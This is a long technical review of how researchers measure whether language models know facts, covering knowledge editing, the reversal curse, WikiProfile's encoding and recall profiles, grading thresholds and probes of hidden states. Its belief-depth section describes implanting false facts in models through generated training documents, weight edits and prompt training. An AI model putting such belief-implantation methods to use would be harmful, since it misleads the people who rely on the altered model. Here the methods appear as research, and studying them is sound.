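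In one of the paper's examples, which illustrates the six kinds of question, an edit gives the musician Prince a new sibling called Nicholas Carminowe. The scores are for Meta's LLaMA 7B on the popular group. ROME edits a model by making a small, targeted change to its weights. The last column gives the scores for the unedited model with the new fact in the prompt, after the words "Imagine that".

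| What the question tests | Example | ROME | Fact in prompt |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Logical consequences | Prince is now Carminowe's sibling | 22.0% | 57.2% |
| Facts about the new object | The professions of Prince's siblings now include Carminowe's | 37.4% | 85.1% |
| Descriptions that lead to the subject | The founder of Paisley Park Records has a new sibling | 16.2% | 67.6% |
| Other names for the subject | So does Prince Roger Nelson | 100% | 100% |
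| Other correct answers | Tyka Nelson is still Prince's sibling | 100% | 100% |
| Unrelated facts about the subject | Prince's mother is the same | 20.6% | 78.0% |

Across all three groups, LLaMA averaged 53% with ROME and 82% with the fact in the prompt. The higher score shows that it could work out many of the implications when given the fact.

ROME's low scores are weaker evidence about how models hold facts learned in ordinary training, because the edits also damaged the model. LLaMA had answered the questions in the last row correctly before the edit, and the edit should not have affected them. Cohen and colleagues also examined 200 of LLaMA's failures with ROME. The model gave the old answer in only about a fifth of them, avoided answering in 45%, and named a wrong object or produced unrelated text in the rest.

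Researchers still use RippleEdits, but its scores are hard to compare across methods. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) applied 100 RippleEdits edits under several conditions, and the number that passed the initial check ranged from 18 to 99. A method that succeeds only with easy edits may then be tested on easier questions than one that succeeds with nearly all edits.

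### Belief depth

A model can repeat an implanted fact without treating it as true. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, measured how far implanted facts behave like facts from ordinary training, which they call belief depth. It has three parts:

- **Generality:** the model uses the fact in related tasks and reasoning.
- **Robustness:** the model keeps to the fact under scrutiny and argument.
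- **Internal similarity:** its hidden states for the implanted statement resemble those for true statements.

Researchers implanted 24 false facts in Llama 3.3 70B, one at a time. Some were plausible, such as the golfer Dustin Johnson turning down a move to LIV Golf in 2022, and some were absurd, such as gravity following an inverse cube law. The experiment concerns belief, because no one can know a false statement, but a tester could ask the same kinds of question about a true statement.

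The researchers compared three ways of implanting a fact. The first was a persuasive prompt, the best of 20 that another model wrote. The second was AlphaEdit, a newer method for making targeted changes to a model's weights. The third was synthetic document finetuning, which continues a model's training on generated articles, textbook passages and other documents that treat the fact as true. The researchers used 40,000 such documents for each fact, mixed with the same number of ordinary web pages.

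The tests of generality used tasks that depended on a false fact but did not mention it. One false fact was that bakers should bake cakes at 450°F rather than the usual 350°F. The tasks for it included writing code for a smart oven, describing safety procedures for a commercial bakery and estimating a bakery's maintenance budget, since hotter ovens wear out differently. Prompted models and models trained on documents usually relied on the false facts, except for absurd ones. Models edited with AlphaEdit generally did not rely on them.

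To test robustness, the researchers told the models that they had just been trained on something false and should reason from first principles. They also asked the models to find the errors in a text based on the false fact, and had another model argue against the fact over four turns. Models given the fact in a prompt often gave it up. Models trained on documents mostly kept it unless it was very implausible, and some argued back. In a separate test, letting Qwen3-32B think for longer made almost no difference. In one example, the model noted in its thinking that 350°F was common advice, then chose 450°F.

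In a further experiment, the researchers told a model to pretend that a false fact was true. It did well on direct questions but poorly when they also told it to scrutinise its reasoning. A model that is pretending can work out what a statement implies, as people do when they discuss a novel. Drawing correct implications therefore shows that a model can reason from a statement, but not that it believes the statement.

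Robustness can be a fault, since a model that resists sound arguments against a falsehood is reasoning badly. Robustness can also be partial. The model trained on inverse cube gravity used that law to solve physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. On Schwitzgebel's view, that model may have been a borderline case of believing the law.

To test internal similarity, Slocum and colleagues trained probes to tell true statements from false ones. Whether a false statement was implanted by prompting or by document training, the probes usually classified it as true and the real fact as false. Yet the prompted models often abandoned the statement under pressure, so a probe can classify a statement as true even when the model does not believe it firmly.

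In a stricter test, the researchers implanted 20 false facts and 20 true ones in the smaller Llama 3.1 8B. They added 20 true facts that they had not implanted, then trained probes on 59 of the 60 topics and tested them on the remaining one. The probes caught most of the falsehoods implanted through documents, but missed all those about events after the model's original training ended and three of the five about plausible earlier events. Even when a probe catches a falsehood, the model may still believe it. The synthetic documents used words of surprise unusually often, and the researchers suspect that the probes partly relied on this.

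In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) tried to train a single model to believe any fact placed in a special part of its prompt. They measured how often Qwen3-8B acted on a new fact without citing the prompt as its source. On simple questions, this rose from 9% before training to 86% after training on documents about 10,000 other facts. The belief was still weaker under challenge than in models trained separately on documents about each fact.

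They then rewarded the model directly for acting on the fact and never citing the prompt. Its scores rose on several tests, but they warn that the training makes the scores harder to trust, because the model may have learned only to appear to believe the fact. As a check, they decoded its hidden states and found that words such as "false" and "wrong" were no more prominent for false facts in the prompt than for true ones.

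### Repeating a fact and using it

What a model can do with a fact depends partly on how its training data presented the fact. When Slocum and colleagues kept the number of documents at 40,000 but made them more varied, their models did no better on direct questions but much better on questions about indirect consequences.

O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026), in *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, examined this with invented facts, most of which conflict with what models already know. They trained small Qwen3 models either on one statement repeated in two formats or on 24 varied examples, which included rewordings, questions with answers, consequences and contrasts with common knowledge. They then asked new questions of five types. One fact was about a made-up metal called Zorvathine, which melts when cooled below −10 °C:

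| Type | What the question asks | Required answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Recall | When the metal is solid and when it is liquid | It turns liquid below −10 °C |
| Paraphrase | What the metal does at temperatures under −10 °C | It melts |
| Application | How to turn a solid piece into liquid | By cooling it to below −10 °C |
| Composition | Whether a container made of the metal could hold liquid nitrogen | No, because the nitrogen is cold enough to melt it |
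| Counterfactual | How cooling affects this metal, in contrast to normal ones | It melts |

Each answer received a strict and a lenient grade. A model that answers the question about liquid nitrogen by saying only that Zorvathine melts below −10 °C passes the lenient grading but not the strict one. For models trained on repeated statements, lenient accuracy was 26 to 28 percentage points higher than strict accuracy, so these models often stated the fact without using it to answer the question. With varied examples, the gap was only 3 to 4 points.

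Repeating the statement for eight times as many steps did not consistently improve accuracy on application, composition or counterfactual questions, although accuracy on recall and paraphrase questions stayed high. A model like this could pass an invariance test and still be unable to use the fact. In another experiment, the researchers trained a model on 24 varied recall and paraphrase prompts, with no worked applications, and the gap fell from 27.4 to 5.4 points. After training on enough forms of the fact, the model could therefore work out consequences that were not in its training data.

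Later training can also remove a model's ability to use a fact. The researchers taught a model 20 facts one after another, then tested it on the first 19. Under strict grading, it answered 1% of questions correctly when every fact was taught as a repeated statement and 46% when every fact was taught with varied examples. In another experiment, this difference came from how the model learned the later facts. It answered 8 to 9% of questions about an earlier fact correctly when the later facts were taught as repeated statements, and 44 to 48% when they were taught with varied examples. How it had learned the earlier fact made no clear difference.

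In 54 cases, a model trained on repeated statements failed every question about an earlier fact. But the statement of that fact typically kept 69% of the log probability it had gained in training, and about the same share of the wrong answers contained material from facts learned later. O'Neill and colleagues take this as a sign that the model may have lost access to the fact rather than the fact itself. The evidence is indirect, because they measured the likelihood of one sentence and did not show that the model could still produce the answer. Some of the forgetting may also reflect general damage, since the model's average score on unrelated tasks fell from 81% to 62% over the 20 facts, even with varied examples.

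### Reversed questions

Reversing a fact is one of the simplest inferences. If Daphne Barrington directed a certain film, then the director of that film is Daphne Barrington. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) found that models they trained on such a fact in one order could not recall it in the other.

They made up people with descriptions, such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'", and trained GPT-3 on 30 wordings of each fact. For some people the name always came before the description, and for others it came after. They then asked new questions in both orders:

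| Order in training | Correct in the same order | Correct in the reverse order |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |

The lower score in the second row is partly due to the grading, since it is harder to match a description word for word than a name. When the researchers gave GPT-3 the description of a person whose name had come first in training, it assigned the correct name no higher a probability than a random name from the same dataset. Its wrong answers were therefore not near misses like BERT's answer about Conti's birthplace. When the researchers put the fact in the prompt instead of the training data, GPT-3 reversed it almost perfectly, so it was capable of the inference.

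*A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) gives the usual explanation. Training on "A is B" directly raises the probability of B after a text containing A. Answering the reversed question depends on the probability of A after a text containing B, which that sentence does not train. These are probabilities of different word sequences, so one can rise without the other.

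More data does not necessarily solve the reversal curse, which persists even after training on trillions of tokens. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) attribute this to Zipf's law. A few items are very common and most are rare, so a rare fact may never appear in both orders. Their remedy was to train models on reversed text as well, while keeping names and other chosen phrases intact.

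Berglund and colleagues also tested GPT-4 on the parents of 1,000 celebrities. It named 79% of the parents correctly, including Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer. Given the parent and asked for the child, it named the celebrity in only 33% of cases, even though they counted a success if any of ten attempts was right. The 33% covers only pairs that GPT-4 had already got right in the other direction, so the gap is larger than these figures suggest. The researchers considered whether GPT-4 was avoiding questions about private individuals because of its training, but Llama-1 models, which had no such training, were also much better at naming the parent than the child.

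Whether such a model knows who Tom Cruise's mother is depends on the definition. The forward and reversed statements express the same fact, so the strict definition counts against a model that believes only one of them. But people often know things that they can recall in only one direction. Someone who knows a friend's birthday may be unable to say who was born on 14 May, and nobody would conclude that they don't know the birthday. Berglund and colleagues note that backward recall is also harder for people, but they know of no human effect as stark as the one in GPT-3.

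Hidden states offer some evidence that models store the two directions of a fact separately. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, found that standard next-token training gave almost no correct reversals. Training models to fill in hidden words worked better. On made-up celebrities, BERT-large got 86% of reversals right and a version of Gemma 3 got 45%. Both scores fell to zero if training never required the model to predict the name that the reversed question asked for. Even in the successful models, the hidden states for a fact and its reverse remained far apart, and they found no consistent linear relation between them. They conclude that the models probably store the two directions as separate entries, although their method could have missed a more complex relation.

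If so, a failed reversal shows that a model lacks the second entry, or cannot reach it, and says little about the first. It would be more worrying if the model denied that Mary Lee Pfeiffer was Tom Cruise's mother when the question gave both names, since that would contradict its own answer. (Models may recognise a reversed fact that they cannot recall, as the next section discusses.)

A model may name the Boardwalk when asked where Oasis first played, but fail to name Oasis when asked which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk. It can still know where Oasis first played, and a tester should report that it recalls the fact only when given the band. If the model names a different band, the tester should check that answer before marking it wrong, because more than one band may have started at the club.

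## Turning many answers into a verdict

Suppose a tester asks a model four questions about Oasis's first concert, two that name the band and two that name the club, and samples eight answers to each. The tester then needs a rule for deciding from the 32 answers whether the model knows the fact.

Suppose we ask the model each of the four questions eight times, and it answers them correctly 8, 7, 6 and 3 times. Its average is 75%, so it passes a rule that requires an average above 50%. It fails a rule that requires more than 50% on every question, because it got the last one right only 37.5% of the time. Passing on any one question is evidence that the model has the fact in some form, while passing on all of them is evidence that it can produce the fact however someone asks. The average estimates how often a user who asks one of these questions will get a right answer.

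Researchers also disagree about the thresholds for classifying a fact as known. *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024) introduced four labels for facts, assigned by asking the model the same question repeatedly with different worked examples in the prompt. A fact is HighlyKnown if greedy decoding always gives the right answer and MaybeKnown if it sometimes does. It is WeaklyKnown if only random sampling ever gives the right answer, and Unknown if neither method ever does.

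Later studies adapted these labels and moved the boundaries. *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack into a LoRA Adapter* (2025) reserves HighlyKnown for questions that a model always gets right and Unknown for those it never does. *When to Trust Context* (2025) counts 28 right answers out of 32 as highly known and 6 out of 32 as weakly known. Aijaz, Ranjan and colleagues (2026), in *Ignorance Is Shared, Knowledge Is Private*, call a fact known if at least 75% of the answers are right, weak if at least 25% are, and unknown otherwise. The same two records therefore get different verdicts:

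| Rule | 28 of 32 right | 6 of 32 right |
| --- | --- | --- |
| *When to Trust Context* | Highly known | Weakly known |
| *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack into a LoRA Adapter* | Maybe known | Maybe known |
| Aijaz and colleagues | Known | Unknown |

### How WikiProfile works

Calderon and colleagues built WikiProfile to separate facts that a model lacks from facts that it has but cannot produce. They had Gemini 2.5 Pro extract facts from the opening paragraphs of Wikipedia pages and write questions about them. They dropped a fact if a web search turned up more than one possible answer to any of its questions. The benchmark has 2,150 facts with ten tasks each. One fact is that the bassist Bobby Paterson formed the Scottish band Love and Money with three former members of another band, Friends Again:

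| Task | What the model sees | Correct answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Completion | The Wikipedia passage, cut off just before the bassist's name | Bobby Paterson |
| Question in context | The same passage, ending with a question about the bassist | Bobby Paterson |
| Direct question, in two phrasings | Which bassist formed Love and Money with three members of Friends Again? | Bobby Paterson |
| Reversed question, in two phrasings | Which band did Bobby Paterson form with three members of Friends Again? | Love and Money |
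| Multiple choice, in four versions | Each direct or reversed question with four options | As above |

The researchers sampled eight answers per task at temperature 1. Each question $q$ gets a grade, which is the number of correct answers divided by the number of correct and incorrect ones:

$$g(q) = \frac{c_q}{c_q + i_q}$$

Let $E_f$ be the two tasks that include the passage, and $Q_f$ the four closed-book questions. The definitions are then:

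$$\text{encodes } f:\;\; \exists\, q \in E_f,\; g(q) > 0.5 \qquad\qquad \text{knows } f:\;\; \forall\, q \in Q_f,\; g(q) > 0.5$$

The researchers count a fact as encoded if the model passes either task with the passage. The passage recreates the setting in which the fact probably appeared during training, so they treat success as a behavioural sign that the model stored the fact. They count the fact as known if the model passes all four closed-book questions. They always test encoding with thinking off, because a model that thinks might work out an answer it had not stored. They test knowing with thinking off and on.

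The two definitions give five profiles. The study covered 13 models from Google and OpenAI and about 4.5 million answers. These are the shares of facts in each profile for four of the models:

| Profile | Meaning | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5 | Gemma 3 27B | Gemma 3 1B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Direct recall | Encoded, and known without thinking | 72.2% | 61.6% | 36.2% | 0.9% |
| Recall with thinking | Encoded, but known only with thinking | 14.9% | 21.5% | 8.6% | 0.5% |
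| Recall failure | Encoded, but not known even with thinking | 10.9% | 12.2% | 31.6% | 13.0% |
| Inference without encoding | Not encoded, but known with thinking | 0.3% | 0.8% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Encoding failure | Neither encoded nor known | 1.6% | 4.0% | 23.1% | 85.2% |

Calderon and colleagues found that Gemini 3 Pro encoded 98.1% of the facts and GPT-5 encoded 95.3%. With thinking off, however, Gemini 3 Pro failed to recall 25.8% of all the facts despite encoding them, and GPT-5 failed on 33.7%. With thinking on, these failures fell to 10.9% for Gemini 3 Pro and 12.2% for GPT-5. Both models are now about a year old. Most of their errors were on facts they could produce in another setting.

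In Calderon and colleagues' results for the Gemma models, going from 1 billion to 27 billion parameters cut encoding failures from 85% to 23%, while recall failures rose from 13% to 32%. Recall failures became more common because the larger model encoded far more facts that it could fail to recall. It also recalled a greater share of what it encoded. The 1B model directly recalled about 6% of its encoded facts, and the 27B model about 47%. Calderon and colleagues nevertheless conclude that scaling increases what a model stores but does not necessarily improve its access to it.

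### A loose test and a strict one

*When a Model Gets a Fact Wrong* (2026), a commentary on the study, points out that a loose test of storage and a strict test of recall will produce a gap between the two whatever the model is like. The size of this effect is easy to calculate. Suppose a model gives the right answer with probability $p$ each time, on every task, and the samples are independent. It passes a question if at least five of its eight answers are right:

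$$P_{\text{pass}} = \sum_{k=5}^{8} \binom{8}{k} p^k (1-p)^{8-k}$$

The model then encodes the fact with probability $1-(1-P_{\text{pass}})^2$ and knows it with probability $P_{\text{pass}}^4$:

| Right answers on every task | Passes one question | Judged to encode the fact | Judged to know the fact |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 60% | 59% | 84% | 12% |
| 70% | 81% | 96% | 42% |
| 80% | 94% | Over 99% | 79% |
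| 90% | 99% | Over 99% | 98% |

A model that is right 60% of the time with or without the passage would usually count as having stored the fact but failed to recall it, even though the passage made no difference.

This cannot explain most of the gap for the strongest models. Calderon and colleagues repeated the analysis with five other thresholds, and these models still encoded nearly all the facts at 0.99, which requires every gradable answer to at least one task to be right. So with the passage, they answered almost perfectly for most facts. If they had done as well without it, they would have passed the closed-book questions too. The number of closed-book questions also explains only part of the gap. GPT-5 passed both direct questions for 82.9% of the facts it encoded, so it failed at least one of them for about 17%, even without counting the reversed questions.

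The threshold affects the verdict on individual facts. If a model recalls a fact 90% of the time, it has a 98% chance of passing all four questions at a threshold of 0.5. At a threshold of 0.99, it must give 32 right answers in a row, so its chance of passing falls to 3%.

### How many answers to sample

To justify using eight samples, Calderon and colleagues repeatedly drew subsets of the answers and recalculated the share of facts that passed each task. With eight answers, the share varied by less than one percentage point. This suggests that the totals are reliable, since errors on thousands of facts largely cancel out, but it is little evidence that the verdict on any one fact is reliable.

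Aijaz and colleagues tested whether individual verdicts are repeatable. They labelled 791,060 facts from Arabic Wikipedia by asking five open models about each one in Arabic and in English, drawing eight answers per question from each model. They then drew eight new answers from one of the models, Gemma 4 12B, for about 5,000 of the facts. The label stayed the same for 98.9% of the unknown facts and 93.3% of the known ones, but for only 59.6% of the weak ones.

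They also checked how often smaller samples gave the same label as all eight answers. One answer gave the same label for about 99% of the unknown facts. For known or weak facts, one answer matched the full label only 57 to 79% of the time, two answers 75 to 87%, and four answers 88 to 94%. A tester who can collect only a limited number of answers can therefore ask every question once and use the remaining samples on the facts the model got right.

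Under the "all" rule, the verdict also depends on the number of answers sampled per question. A fact that a model recalls 60% of the time is above the 0.5 threshold, but with eight answers per question it has only a 12% chance of counting as known. With 100 answers per question, the chance rises to about 90%. Small samples therefore make facts that the model recalls only moderately often more likely to be judged "not known", because a fact fails if the score on even one of the four questions falls short by chance.

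### Refusals, partial answers and graders

WikiProfile's grader labels each answer correct, incorrect, partial or other. A partial answer is right but at a different level of detail, such as "photographer" for "documentary photographer". "Other" covers refusals and answers the grader cannot check. The question's grade leaves out partial and other answers, so a question with three correct answers, one incorrect, two partial and two refusals gets 3/4, or 75%.

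Leaving refusals out of the grade can give odd results. A model that says "I don't know" seven times and gives the right answer once scores 100%, but it would score 12.5% if refusals counted as failures. Leaving them out makes sense for testing whether the model has the fact, since a refusal is not a wrong answer, but makes less sense for estimating how often users will get the answer.

Sometimes all eight answers to a question are "partial" or "other", and the question has no grade. When the researchers dropped every fact with such a question, they lost 5 to 13% of the facts for the commercial models and 46% for Gemma 3 1B. They instead dropped a fact only if both questions of a pair had no grade, which removed 1 to 3% for the commercial models. The profiles barely changed. The drawback is that some facts can count as known based on only one phrasing.

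Gemini 2.5 Pro graded the answers. It had also written the questions and was one of the 13 models under test. As a check, GPT-5 graded 4,160 of the answers too, and the two graders agreed on 98.2%. One disagreement was over whether "approximately 160 million" is correct when the reference answer is 159.2 million. Both graders could still have made the same mistakes, but a few errors would rarely change a verdict, because regrading one answer matters only when a question is close to the threshold.

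Graders that compare strings need more care. In a pilot by Aijaz and colleagues, the grader counted only 6 of 200 facts as known in English, and 30 after they added alternative names for the answers. The final version still disagreed with a language-model judge on 5 to 13% of answers, mostly by rejecting answers that the judge accepted.

A strict grader can also make training look more effective than it is. In *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, Ma and Hewitt (2026) rewarded the open model GPT-OSS-20B for right answers to trivia questions. Its score rose from 36.5% to 63.6% when the answer had to match the reference exactly, but only from 60.1% to 70.0% when a second model extracted the answer from the response and the grader checked whether it contained the reference. Much of the larger gain probably came from the model learning to give answers in the expected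 form.

### Rare facts

To see which facts are hard to recall, Calderon and colleagues compared facts from the least-viewed fifth of the Wikipedia pages they used with facts from the most-viewed fifth. Gemini 3 Pro encoded 94.5% of the rare facts and 99.5% of the popular ones, a gap of 5 points. Among the facts it encoded, it directly recalled 63.3% of the rare ones and 84.6% of the popular ones, a gap of about 21 points. For 10 of the 13 models, the recall gap was substantially larger than the encoding gap.

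*When a Model Gets a Fact Wrong* argues that this pattern is firmer evidence than the overall gap, because an artefact of the two tests would have affected rare and popular facts alike. But an easy test also shrinks differences, since scores near 100% have little room to vary. Measured by the ratio of failure rates, rarity affects encoding more than recall. Gemini 3 Pro failed to encode rare facts eleven times as often as popular ones (5.5% against 0.5%), but failed to recall them only 2.4 times as often (36.7% against 15.4%).

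Either way, for every rare fact that Gemini 3 Pro failed to encode, there were about six that it encoded but did not directly recall. More training data might still help with the encoded facts, if seeing a fact in more settings makes it easier to recall.

### Recognition without recall

Nearly all the models did worse on reversed questions. GPT-5 passed both direct questions for 82.9% of the facts it encoded, but both reversed questions for only 74%. But with multiple-choice questions, nine models did better on the reversed versions than on the direct ones, and the other four did about equally well. Luck is unlikely to explain this, since a model that picks at random among four options gets at least five out of eight right only about 3% of the time.

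Calderon and colleagues conclude that the reversal curse is a failure of recall because, in their view, a model that can recognise the answer must have the association in both directions. But a model that has stored only the forward fact could also recognise the answer. Suppose the question is which band first played at the Boardwalk, and Oasis is one of the options. The model could check each band in turn, find that Oasis goes with the Boardwalk, and choose it. The options give the model the name it needs to use the fact in the direction it learned. The result therefore shows that the model has the fact, but not that it has stored it in both directions.

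Recognition also seems to come earlier in training than recall. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) trained eight open models on invented facts, such as the cure for a made-up disease. The models learned to judge whether a proposed answer was right before they could give the answer themselves. When training moved on to unrelated facts, recall collapsed while recognition declined more slowly.

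A recognition test needs wrong answers as well as right ones, or a model could pass by approving everything. Davidson and colleagues therefore subtract the score that a model would get by always giving the more common verdict. If $\alpha$ is the share of proposed answers that are wrong and $U$ is the model's accuracy, the corrected score is:

$$U' = U - \max(\alpha,\, 1-\alpha)$$

If 10% of the proposed answers are wrong, a model that always says "yes" is 90% accurate but has a corrected score of zero. As with contrast pairs, the wrong answers should be close to the right one. For the capital of France, "London" is a better wrong answer than "banana".

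Another of their experiments shows that a model's approval of a proposed answer can be misleading. They changed a fact that a model had learned and trained the model on the new version. When asked an open question, the model gave the new answer and almost never the old one. But when they proposed the answers one at a time, it approved both. A tester who proposed only the new answer would have concluded that the model had fully updated.

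### What thinking recovers

In WikiProfile, thinking helped most where recall was weakest. It raised Gemini 3 Pro's recall of rare facts by 20.1 points and of popular ones by 11.3. For GPT-5, it raised recall by 19 points on reversed questions and 12 on direct ones, which cut the gap between the two kinds of question from 9 points to 2.

This is surprising, because the questions need no chain of reasoning. Calderon and colleagues consider three explanations. Thinking may make answers more varied, so one of them is more likely to be right. It may let the model infer the answer from other facts. Or it may help the model retrieve a fact it has stored.

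Thinking made models trained to do it, such as Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5, right more consistently. This counts against the explanation that thinking helps by making answers more varied, because more variety would not make a model more consistent. The Gemma models, which think only when a prompt tells them to, became more likely to be right at least once but less likely to be right nearly every time.

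Calderon and colleagues tested whether thinking helps models infer facts or recall them by comparing facts that a model encoded with facts that it did not. In models trained to think, thinking recovered 40 to 65% of the facts that they encoded but did not directly know. It recovered far fewer of the facts they did not encode (5 to 15% in the researchers' summary, 5 to 20% in the paper). The researchers take this as evidence that thinking mainly helps recall.

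The comparison favours that conclusion for two reasons. First, many of the encoded facts were near misses. In larger models, 40 to 50% of failures involved only the reversed questions, so for those facts thinking had to fix only one direction. A fact the model could not complete even when given the passage was probably much further from passing. Second, there were few unencoded facts to compare. Gemini 3 Pro had only about 40, and thinking recovered about six of them.

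The profiles also slightly overstate what models know when thinking is on. A fact counts as known if the model passes with thinking or without it, which gives the model two chances. If a model recalls a fact 70% of the time in both modes, it has a 42% chance of passing in each mode alone, but a 67% chance in at least one.

Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, examined how thinking helps. They sampled 100 answers per question with thinking on and 100 with it off, and used a score called pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ answers is right. If $c$ of $n$ sampled answers are right, the estimate is:

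$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \bigg/ \binom{n}{k}$$

This is the loosest form of the "any" rule. A model that guesses at random among 50 names has an 87% chance of giving the right one at least once in 100 tries. To limit guessing, the researchers chose relations with many possible answers, such as a person's spouse, for one of their two sets of questions. They also gave both modes the same number of tries. Thinking raised the score for all three models on both sets, in some cases nearly doubling it for Qwen3-32B, and the advantage often grew with $k$.

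They then replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's thinking with the phrase "Let me think." repeated to the same length. Its accuracy with a single answer rose from 20.6% without thinking to 26.2% on one set of questions, and from 45.7% to 55.4% on the other. Using the phrase just once helped less, so the model seems to benefit from the extra computation even when the text has no content. But filler longer than about 2,000 tokens made the results worse on one set.

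The content of the thinking also mattered. The researchers extracted the facts the model had mentioned while thinking, removed any that gave away the answer, and gave the rest to the model with thinking off. This recovered most of the benefit of thinking and worked much better than filler of the same length. With thinking off, for example, the model got the tenth king of Nepal wrong on its own but right when given a list of the earlier kings.

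On SimpleQA questions, the final answer was right 41.4% of the time when every fact in the thinking was correct, and 26.4% when at least one was wrong. Some of this difference arises because hard questions produce more wrong facts and more wrong answers, but a smaller difference remained between attempts at the same question. Even this smaller difference does not prove that the wrong facts caused the wrong answers, since an attempt that starts badly may produce both.

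Thinking may also improve guessing. After Ma and Hewitt trained GPT-OSS-20B on trivia, it often gave the right answer earlier in its thinking rather than reasoning more deeply, and they say it sometimes seems just to guess better. Thinking helped little with obscure facts in the study by Aijaz and colleagues, raising the share that Gemma 4 12B knew from 6.5% to 9.0% in Arabic and from 10.0% to 11.7% in English.

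### Storage or inference

WikiProfile's claim that models store nearly all the facts depends on whether completing a passage correctly shows that a model has stored the fact. The passages have a median length of 100 words, and a model might use the clues in them to infer an answer it never stored. The researchers tried to prevent this by turning thinking off and excluding guessable answers. Their instructions rule out "Airlink is based in Johannesburg, ___", for instance, because anyone who knows where Johannesburg is can fill the blank.

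Gemma 3 1B, the smallest model, passed at least one of the two tasks for only 14% of the facts, so the passages do not often give the answer away to a weak model. But a stronger model can infer more from the same clues. One way to measure this would be to test a model on passages about events after its training ended. It could not have stored those facts, so its success rate would show how often it can infer the answer from the passage.

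A model may have stored a fact, but not in the form a task needs. *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (2026) presents evidence that models store the same fact separately for different kinds of task, whereas *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* takes its title from the idea that a fact is in one place and the model either finds it or does not. If storage is separate, a model that completes the passage but fails the question may have one copy of the fact and lack the other. Training on questions might help such a model, but better recall would not.

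The finding of near-complete storage is also specific to particular facts and models. Aijaz and colleagues found that 67 to 93% of the facts in each language were unknown to the five open models. They argue that these facts are missing rather than hard to recall, because for over 90% of them the right answer never appeared in eight attempts. But they did not show the models the source passages, so a fact that a model can recall only with such help would also look missing. They concede that the cause could be either missing storage or failed recall.

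### What the four questions leave out

Calderon and colleagues required success under two phrasings, then tested whether phrasing affected the results. They found no significant differences in 104 tests, which covered 13 models, with and without thinking, on four pairs of tasks. But they corrected strictly for the number of tests, so a lone result would have needed a p-value below about 0.0001 to count as significant. They also compared only overall performance under each phrasing, which can stay nearly equal while many individual verdicts change, as the SimpleQA results for GPT-4.1 showed.

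The four questions also include no contrast pair, so a model can pass them by habit. Suppose a model answers "the Boardwalk" whenever someone asks where a Manchester band first played, and "Oasis" whenever someone asks which band started at a Manchester club. It would pass all four questions about Oasis, and WikiProfile would count the fact as known. The questions do measure more than stability, because a model that repeats the same wrong answer fails. A model that answers "the Boardwalk" to every question also fails, because the reversed questions ask for a band.

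Excluding guessable facts makes such cases less likely, and the multiple-choice versions make the model choose between similar options, but neither tests what the model would say about another band. A tester could add a direct question about the Smiths and a reversed question about the Ritz, and withdraw the verdict if the model again answered "the Boardwalk" or "Oasis". WikiProfile has no such questions, so we can't tell from its figures how many of the facts it counts as known would pass this test.

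## When a model stores an answer it does not give

WikiProfile used behaviour alone to show that models often fail to recall facts they store. Researchers have also studied such failures by controlling exactly what a model reads in training and by training probes on its hidden states. In all of these cases the model is trying to answer. (A later section covers models that withhold an answer deliberately.)

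### Facts memorised word for word

In an early demonstration, *Physics of Language Models* (2023), Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li invented 100,000 people and wrote a short biography of each, with facts such as birth date, university and employer. They trained models to reproduce the biographies word for word, then trained them further to answer questions about half of the people. The models still answered few questions correctly about the other half, however much they were trained on questions.

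Models trained on several biographies of each person, which differed in wording and sentence order, answered most of the questions correctly. Rewriting the biographies of only some people also made it easier to get facts about the others from the models.

Probes of the hidden state at a person's name suggested why. After training on a single version of each biography, that state carried little information about, say, the person's employer, and the model needed the biography's earlier sentences to produce the employer's name. After training on varied text, the person's name was enough. Similarly, a model could recite an article that says Oasis first played at the Boardwalk, yet fail when someone asks where the band first played, because it has encoded the fact but can't recall it. This is most likely to happen with obscure facts, because well-known facts appear in many different texts.

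### How *Inside-Out* measures knowledge

In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman and colleagues looked for facts that a model's hidden states reveal but its outputs do not. They measure knowledge by how well a model ranks possible answers, whether or not it would generate them. For a question $q$, they pair every correct answer $a$ with every plausible incorrect answer $\tilde a$ and give each answer a score $S$. The model's knowledge is the share of pairs in which the correct answer scores higher:

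$$K_q = \frac{1}{|\Omega|} \sum_{(a,\tilde a)\,\in\,\Omega} \mathbb{1}\left[S(q,a) > S(q,\tilde a)\right]$$

Here $\Omega$ is the set of pairs, and the bracket is 1 if the inequality holds and 0 otherwise, so a tie counts as a failure. In the full definition, $K$ is the average of $K_q$ over all paraphrases of the question. The model knows the fact perfectly if $K = 1$.

The result depends on the score. An external score uses only the probabilities that the model gives to tokens, while an internal score can use its hidden states. A model has hidden knowledge of a set of facts if an internal score gives a higher average $K$ than every external score, by a margin $\Delta$ that rules out chance:

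$$\overline{K}_{\text{internal}} \;>\; \max_{S\,\in\,\text{external}} \overline{K}_S + \Delta$$

The researchers tested three external scores and one internal one:

| Score | What it measures |
| --- | --- |
| Generation probability (external) | The probability that the model generates this answer |
| Length-adjusted probability (external) | The same, averaged over the answer's tokens so that long answers are not at a disadvantage |
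| Verification (external) | The probability of "correct" when the model sees the answer and must judge it correct or incorrect |
| Probe (internal) | A linear classifier's estimate, from the hidden state, that the answer is correct |

They applied these scores to Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B, using about 1,700 questions for each model. Each question was about a person's spouse, a book's author, a product's manufacturer or a musician's record label. The answers are hard to guess, and each question usually has only one correct answer.

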